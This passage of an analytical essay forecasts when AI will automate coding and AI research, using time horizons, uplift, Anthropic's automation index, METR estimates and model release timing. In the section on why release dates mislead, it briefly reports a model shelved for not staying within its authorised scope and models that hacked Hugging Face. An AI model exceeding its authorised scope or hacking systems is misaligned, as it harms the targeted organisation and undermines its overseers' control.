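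The doubling time was the more important change. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a work-year. At 4 months each, these doublings take 43 months, compared with 59 at the old rate. Lowering the requirement saves another 6 months. But 43 months from February 2026 is September 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, so his forecast depends largely on future doublings taking less than 4 months.

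In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder, partly because nobody knows what time horizon it would need. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, the simple version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

$$T = T_2\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Here u is the present uplift, U the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and T₂ the doubling time of the excess. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for T₂. Counting from August 2026, these values and some alternatives from the same update give:

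| Assumptions | Time needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The threshold matters less than the present uplift, which is very hard to measure. The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic staff seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The earlier figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they are not quite comparable.

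A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that uplift measures how much AI helps human engineers, not whether it can replace them. If one part of the work still requires people, AI alone produces nothing, however large the uplift. The full version of the model tries to allow for a few tasks that AI learns very late, but current uplift is little evidence about them.

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Revenue growth can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But throughout that period, OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The combined revenue grew faster because Anthropic's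 share of it increased, even though neither company's growth rate rose.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model understated the uncertainty, so he lowered his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

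### Grading the scenario

The project also tracks how fast events are progressing compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*. It estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's in April 2026, and at 70 to 90% in August, depending on the measures used and how it combined them. The scenario's automated coder arrives 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 2.3 years, in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

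This calculation assumes that reality stays a constant fraction behind the scenario. But progress in the scenario accelerates because AI speeds up research, and reality was much further behind on this research speed-up than on most other measures. Part of that gap came from the forecasters lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. If the feedback from AI to research is weaker than the scenario assumes, benchmarks could keep pace with it for a year or two and then fall behind. Some of the scenario's political predictions were already wrong. For example, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, as far as the forecasters could tell.

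### What Anthropic's automation index measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Forecasters therefore need figures from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the research and did none of it with full autonomy.

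Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

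A task counts towards the 26% only when it reaches the "leads" level. If many tasks improve steadily and pass that level at about the same time, the index jumps, as an all-or-nothing benchmark score does. Two readings are also too few to establish the shape of the curve. A straight line through them reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in early 2027.

Even an exact index would not give the speed of research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

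$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the rest, or smaller, if people must check everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck.

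In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The goal specifies the tasks and the supervision, but not how much faster OpenAI's research goes. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

In September Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later system card gave about 1.7, and METR's November estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9. These revisions within about two months show how much a few additional models can change the latest slope.

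The estimated speedup also depends on the choice of change point. In an analysis from the spring, Anthropic found that its models had improved 1.86 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before. Moving the change point to Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, raised the ratio to 4.28, because a single strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, then largely determined the slope after the change point.

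METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling.

People who have seen similar evidence still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it has, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low catastrophic risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic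 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish has promised that Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy, will come in the weeks after METR's report.

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, those using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for an earlier model. This could be compatible with a twofold acceleration, because by Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work and none on the rest doubles the overall pace.

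The polls may also be wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on some of them. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

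Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from this how much research had sped up, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work took half the time, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise means that the proportions have changed. Researchers may be making good use of code that is now easier to produce, or they may be testing many more worthless ideas.

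### Arguments for a faster or slower loop

The strongest evidence for a fast feedback loop comes from METR, which looked inside Anthropic for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It found none likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

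METR is less sure about bottlenecks than this suggests. Its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its interviewees also said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. Such a speed-up reaches Amdahl's limit sooner than one from autonomous research would, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

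The figure also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR suggests that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the older scores were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

Naam's evidence that AI has improved more slowly on OpenAI's real research than on benchmarks suggests a slower feedback loop. The loop depends on real research, so if he is right, rapid progress on well-specified tasks does little to speed up further AI progress. METR's result does not refute this, because it also measures progress on well-specified tasks. But Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company, and METR's interviews suggest that AI is already speeding up real work at another.

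According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because the curves have not flattened so far. This is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-shaped curve does not show where it will level off. A stall within months is less likely if the curves are still rising, but we can infer little from this about 2028.

### Why release dates mislead

Companies speed up their AI research with their best internal models, not the ones they sell. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later, which is close to the 1.2-month gap in the *AI 2027* forecast. The gap has probably grown since, because Anthropic had three unreleased models by November, and the oldest had finished training in July. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, outsiders who are three months behind miss almost a full doubling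 of the time horizon.

A changing gap between the end of training and release also distorts the trend. Suppose a company finishes training two models a year apart, and releases the first after one month and the second after four. The releases are then 15 months apart, so progress looks 20% slower than it was. An analyst who dates the old model by its release and the new one by the end of its training makes the opposite error, because 12 months of progress then appear to have taken 11.

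AI companies do not release every model they develop. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out, leaving a gap in the public sequence of versions. A forecaster who saw only releases could have mistaken this safety decision for a slowdown in capability.

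Shelving a release delays the public crossing of a threshold but not necessarily the internal one, since the company may keep using the model for research. A pause in training affects both. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If all progress stopped for two weeks, the time horizon would be about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small to see in METR's data. A one-year halt would be obvious in the data and would delay every later milestone by a year, whether doubling times were getting shorter or longer. If researchers kept developing algorithms while training was stopped, they could make up part of the lost time afterwards.

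In August, the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A forecast of when an automated coder will actually arrive therefore has to add the chance of a deliberate delay. For example, a 30% chance of a one-year halt makes the average date 3.6 months later. But the actual delay would be either nothing or a year, so a forecast with two peaks describes the uncertainty better than a single later date.
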